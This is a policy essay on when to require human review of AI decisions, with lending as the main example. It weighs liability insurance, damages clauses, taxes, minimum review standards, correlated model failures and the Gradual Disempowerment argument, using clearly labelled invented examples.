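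*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for risky practices, whereas an auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. Weil also opposes shielding certified developers from lawsuits, because the shield would reward them only for the steps needed to qualify for it. Since insurers can't cover the most extreme catastrophes, Weil would add public oversight, cost-sharing among developers and punitive damages for near misses. The proposal covers developers, but the same reasoning applies to a small lender that rents AI.

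At present, insurers are instead moving to exclude AI damage from their policies. CSIS cites a report that American state regulators approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude it from corporate policies, and counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, with no standard regulated product to replace the cover. Specialist insurers do sell AI cover, but CSIS says the most they offer is $25 million to $50 million per customer. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, quotes the head of the broker Marsh warning of "real confusion and uncertainty".

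A lack of insurance cover could strengthen or weaken oversight. A large bank without cover pays for its own mistakes, so it has more reason to check its AI's work, but a small firm may go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid. Insurers could in principle require human oversight as a condition of cover, but they can't see how their customers use AI or how seriously people review it, as CSIS points out.

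#### How much a promise is worth in court

A firm that keeps capable reviewers could prove it by promising clients a large payment if its work fails, since a careless firm couldn't afford the same promise. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) examines how large a payment courts would enforce. The payment has to exceed the loss to compensate clients on average, because they can't prove every failure. Suppose a client could normally prove 85 percent of failures, but misses 40 percent of those because the AI that checks the work shares the blind spots of the AI that did it. The client can then prove only 51 percent of failures, so the payment has to be nearly twice the loss.

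American courts compare agreed damages with the anticipated or actual loss, so in Bauer's model promises to pay them are unenforceable there. English courts ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest, and they have upheld a default interest rate of four times the standard rate. No court is known to have ruled on whether keeping people able to step in for AI is such an interest.

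In Bauer's model, a withdrawal by insurers can do lasting damage. If the cover firms can get falls below about 1.8 times the value of a job, promises of large payments stop being credible, and English courts no longer see an interest worth protecting. Enforceable payments then fall to plain compensation and stay there even after insurance returns. This can happen if insurers withdraw for three periods, but not if they withdraw for one. The result would favor keeping modest cover available now over restoring generous cover later. But the threshold comes from assumed values, and the argument holds only if courts reason as the model assumes. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, also concedes that parties might avoid the problem by drafting the payment differently. Ordinary policyholders could rarely get such a promise anyway.

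### One goal, one instrument

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen argued in 1952 that a government generally needs at least as many independent instruments as it has goals. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI whatever its price, and sellers pass the whole tax on to them. A 10 percent tax then raises about $9 billion and cuts AI use by about 9 percent, while a 100 percent tax raises $50 billion and halves AI use. If a government wants to raise only $9 billion but also halve AI use to save jobs, no single rate does both. Neither rate gives anyone a reason to check what the AI does.

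The evidence on taxes suggests raising revenue through broad taxes, such as those on consumption. Payroll tax cuts and help for displaced workers address job losses better than a tax on AI does. Oversight then needs its own policy, which could be a minimum standard, liability or both. These policies affect each other, since liability protects some jobs by making unreliable AI more expensive, but the government can adjust the others to allow for this.

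An invented example with three lenders shows how standards and liability combine. Each tenth of decisions reviewed costs a lender $30,000. At a large bank, reviewing the riskiest tenth prevents $100,000 of harm, the next $60,000, the third $40,000 and the fourth $25,000, so the best share to review is 30 percent. A start-up has the same risks but could pay for at most a fifth of the harm before going bankrupt. A third lender's AI errs a third as often as the bank's, so only the first tenth is worth reviewing. The table gives the harm prevented minus the cost of review.

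| Rule | Bank reviews | Start-up reviews | Accurate lender reviews | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability alone | 30% | 0% | 10% | $113,000 |
| 20% minimum alone | 20% | 20% | 20% | $193,000 |
| 30% minimum alone | 30% | 30% | 30% | $197,000 |
| 20% minimum, with liability above it | 30% | 20% | 20% | $203,000 |
| Full liability with compulsory insurance | 30% | 30% | 10% | $223,000 |

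The minimum increases oversight at the start-up, and liability makes the bank go beyond the minimum. If meeting the minimum protected a lender from lawsuits, the bank would stop at 20 percent and the combination would achieve no more than the minimum alone. Compulsory insurance works best, but only if the insurer can tell how risky each lender is and charge accordingly.

The minimum also has to produce real review. If the start-up met it with reviewers who caught nothing, at a third of the normal cost, the combination would be worth $83,000, which is less than liability alone would be worth. A government that can't test reviewers should therefore put more weight on liability and insurance, while one whose firms can't pay damages or get insurance should put more weight on testing reviewers.

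### When the AI makes fewer mistakes than people

A human reviewer can make an accurate AI's decisions less accurate. Suppose an AI gets 10 of every 1,000 loan applications wrong. A reviewer catches 4 of those mistakes but wrongly reverses half a percent of the 990 correct decisions, which adds about 5 and leaves about 11 errors. If accuracy on each decision were all that mattered, the lender should stop using the reviewer, and a mandate to keep her would cost money, delay loans and increase errors. The experiments on human reviewers suggest that this problem is common. Where it occurs, the case for keeping oversight must rest on something other than correcting individual decisions.

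#### Failures that many systems share

An average error rate doesn't show how mistakes are distributed. Suppose loan officers wrongly refuse 4 percent of good applicants, and officers at different lenders make unrelated mistakes. A good applicant who applies to three lenders has about a 6 in 100,000 chance of being refused by all three. If the lenders instead share an AI that wrongly refuses 1 percent of good applicants, and always the same ones, her chance is 1,000 in 100,000. The AI makes a quarter as many mistakes, but it makes it about 150 times as likely that all three lenders will refuse her.

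Real loan officers share prejudices and rely on the same credit scores, so the true gap is smaller. Lenders could also use different models, but this may help less than it seems. Bauer cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one test, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

Watching for shared failures takes few people. Suppose a defect affects 1 percent of decisions and a reviewer recognizes it half the time she sees it. If she checks a random sample of 600 files, she has a 95 percent chance of spotting at least one case, whether the lender makes a hundred thousand decisions or ten million. She then needs enough experience to recognize that the case is part of a pattern, and the authority to stop the system. This strongly supports having a small, expert team, but it doesn't support having a person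 approve every loan.

#### Someone who can answer for the decision

People may also want a person to explain a decision and answer for it, but that doesn't require a person to review the decision in advance. A lender can be liable for its AI's refusals without employing any reviewers, and having an employee sign each refusal may only give the lender someone to blame. Applicants benefit more from being able to appeal to someone who can get the relevant evidence and change the result. Appeals also delay only disputed decisions, whereas a bank that waited for approval before blocking a stolen card would give the thief time to spend. But appeals don't help people who never learn that a decision was wrong, so the lender would still need to check a random sample of decisions.

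#### People's influence over institutions

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less need to serve them, even if no AI system ever disobeys anyone. People who lose influence in one area are also more likely to lose it in others, since companies that need fewer workers can use their wealth to shape the law. Kulveit and colleagues discuss several remedies, including human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue to support human participation.

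On this view, a reviewer matters because she can refuse. If a government needs thousands of officials to cut off benefits, order arrests or seize property, some of them may refuse to carry out an unlawful order, a risk it doesn't face if it needs only software. The argument is much weaker for travel insurance claims, where a clerk's power to refuse gives the public hardly any influence over the insurer.

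The argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured how much influence a given reviewer preserves. People can also keep influence through elections, courts and ownership of companies, though Kulveit and colleagues would reply that these depend on institutions that still need people. Officials who can refuse unlawful orders can also refuse lawful ones, or treat some applicants worse than others. And if the AI is usually right, reviewers may stop disagreeing with it and no longer use the power they formally have.

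Keeping oversight for this reason also means accepting more avoidable mistakes as AI improves. For arrests or the use of force, a government could reasonably accept slower and somewhat worse decisions, much as many countries keep juries without claiming that untrained jurors make the fewest errors. It should state this reason openly, because a mandate justified by error correction would lose that justification once the AI became more accurate than the reviewer.
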